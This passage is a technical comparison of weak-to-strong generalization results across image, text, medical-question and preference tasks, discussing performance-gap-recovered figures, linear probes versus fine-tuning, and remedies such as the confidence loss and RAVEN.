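In a two-class task, a soft label adds only the teacher's degree of certainty, but on ImageNet it also shows which classes look alike. The chess labels convey neither kind of information.

The language and ImageNet experiments also differ in how many true labels the teacher had relative to the ceiling model. In the language tasks, each learned from half of a dataset, so they had about the same number. On ImageNet, the teacher, AlexNet, had 32 times as many as DINO's ceiling probe, which raises the PGR.

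The image and text students also differ in what they can do before they see any weak labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the students began only 4.1 points below their teachers. When Burns and colleagues showed their largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the models did about as well on many tasks as after fine-tuning. In chess, some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so a student can beat its teacher and still have lost ability. A DINO probe starts at chance accuracy, so its improvement over AlexNet is clearer evidence of learning from weak labels than a similar PGR on text would be.

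### How much the linear probe matters

OpenAI's vision students are linear probes, while its main text students are fully fine-tuned models. To see whether this matters, Burns and colleagues repeated part of the language experiment with probes. They froze both teacher and student and trained a new linear layer on each. The trends with model size looked similar to those from fine-tuning. They found the setup reliable enough for trying out methods quickly, and the confidence loss and bootstrapping first showed promise in this setup.

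Using a probe therefore probably doesn't explain, on its own, why the stronger DINO student had the lower PGR. But the text test doesn't quite match the ImageNet setup, because its teacher and student are both probes, whereas on ImageNet only the student is a probe and the teacher, AlexNet, is a fully trained network.

The image and text results differ more in accuracy than in trend. On a subset of the language tasks, models trained on true labels averaged 72 percent with a probe and 82 percent with fine-tuning. DINO's ViT-B/16 loses less than 5 points on ImageNet when a probe replaces fine-tuning, so its features separate the classes fairly well even without fine-tuning.

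Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve the student's features, making the correct answers easier to extract with a linear classifier. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, accuracy reached 78 percent, closing 60 percent of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning. A probe on frozen DINO features can't benefit from this, so OpenAI's ImageNet results may understate what AlexNet's labels could achieve. But fine-tuning also gives the student more capacity to fit AlexNet's errors, and no one has tried both methods with AlexNet and DINO.

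### The same methods on reviews, medicine and preferences

Jeon and colleagues provide the closest comparison within a single study, because they ran most of their image methods on text too. In Amazon-WILDS, the model predicts the star rating of a product review, and the shift is to reviewers who were absent from the teacher's training data. In the medical task, the teacher learned from Indian exam questions and the student from the teacher's answers to American ones. The teacher is Llama 3.2 1B for the Llama student and Qwen2.5-0.5B for the other students. Each result is the average of three runs, and the columns from "Plain" onwards give PGR in percent.

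| Data | Student | Teacher accuracy | Ceiling | Plain | Confidence loss | Simple ensemble | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, no shift | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.74 | 71.33 | 31.0 | 17.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |
| Reviews, no shift | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.71 | 69.42 | 52.6 | 27.4 | 46.1 | 72.0 |
| Reviews, shifted | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.17 | 72.15 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| Reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.34 | 70.78 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 29.2 | 85.9 |
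| Reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5-14B | 66.34 | 75.66 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Medicine, shifted | Meditron-7B | 25.70 | 27.60 | 17.9 | 30.5 | −2.6 | 42.6 |
| Medicine, shifted | Meditron-70B | 25.70 | 36.37 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

Most of these gaps are tiny. For the Llama student without a shift, 0.1 points of accuracy correspond to 6 points of PGR, and plain training improves accuracy by only half a point. On ImageNet, plain training raised accuracy by about 12 points over AlexNet. The PGRs of 53 and 61 percent are similar, but the image student improved on its teacher about 13 times as much as the text student did. The results with Meditron-7B are even weaker, since a ceiling of 27.6 percent is barely above guessing if the questions have four options.

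Plain training on text recovers a smaller share of the gap under a shift, as it did on images, but for a different reason. The Llama student beat its teacher by about half a point with or without the shift, and the Qwen2.5-7B student's gain grew from 0.9 to 1.35 points. PGR fell because the gap to the ceiling more than doubled. The shifted runs also had more fine-tuning data, which probably helped the ceiling models. New reviewers seem to be a mild shift, since the teachers lost only about 1.5 points. The review data has nothing like the satellite images, on which every student with a single teacher scored below AlexNet.

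For the preference task, Jeon and colleagues went beyond OpenAI's reward modelling by training the student to write answers. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judged which of two answers was better, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write answers more like the preferred ones. GPT-4o then compared the student's answers with its answers from before training, and the share of new answers GPT-4o preferred replaced accuracy in the PGR formula. With plain training, PGR was 23 percent when teacher and student were both trained on harmlessness, 22 percent when the teacher had been trained on helpfulness instead, and 41 percent when a teacher trained on summaries judged how human-like answers were.

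These figures are higher than OpenAI's 10 percent, but they are based on GPT-4o's judgments of written answers, not on how well a model predicts human choices. Jeon and colleagues also report the same weak baseline, a 59.82 percent win rate, for teachers trained on helpfulness and those trained on harmlessness, so their PGR may not reflect any harm the shift did to the teacher.

### Which remedies work on both

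RAVEN improved on plain training on ImageNet, on the three datasets of shifted images, in every text row, and in all three preference tests, where its PGRs were between 50 and 59 percent. No other method in the study was as consistent. Averaging three teachers with equal weights helped on all four image datasets but lowered PGR in six of the seven text rows. The Bayesian ensemble, which failed badly on ImageNet, gave a negative PGR in every text row.

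Methods that discard suspicious labels did better on images than on text. Liu and Alahi found that filtering helped in every case they tested. EleutherAI removed the 10 percent of text labels that disagreed most with a probe on the student's features, which mostly gave worse results than plain training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about, which helped when the labels were around 60 percent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. They also tried the loss (1 − p^q)/q, which later became part of the Waterbirds remedy, and saw no improvement on text.

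Letting the student relabel its own training data hasn't worked on text either. EleutherAI found no consistent improvement after two rounds, and Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell. The Noisy Student rounds raised accuracy on ImageNet, but they also used the true labels.

The confidence loss has the least consistent results. It produced OpenAI's best text result, but in EleutherAI's tests it beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets with an average improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI's models may be too small to benefit. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Under those assumptions, Llama 3 8B corresponds to 1/62,500 of GPT-4's compute, a range in which OpenAI's curves show little benefit.

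Jeon and colleagues found the reverse of the usual contrast between text and images. The confidence loss lowered PGR in six of the seven text rows and, slightly, in all four pairs taught by GPT-2. On images, it raised PGR in all four pairs in the model-size comparison and on every dataset in the main comparison except the satellite images. AdaptConf, which sets the weight separately for each example, lowered PGR in all seven text rows but raised it on ImageNet.

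The student's lead over its teacher explains this better than the type of data does. On ImageNet, the plainly trained student led AlexNet by 12 points, and the loss added 7 points of PGR. On shifted reviews, the Llama student led by only 0.4 points, so its disagreements with the teacher were nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and the loss cut PGR from 11 percent to almost zero. Qwen2.5-14B led by 4.6 points, and its PGR fell by less than 2 points. Among the text results, the loss helped most where the lead was largest, with GPT-4 under a very weak teacher.

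The confidence loss can fail even when the student has a large lead. With CLIP students on DomainNet, the fixed confidence loss failed badly on infographics, although plain training had put the student 4 points ahead. Burns and colleagues saw related losses fail on text when one class was much more common than the other, or when they left out the step that keeps the student's predicted classes balanced. Image classifiers with hundreds of classes have to do without that step.
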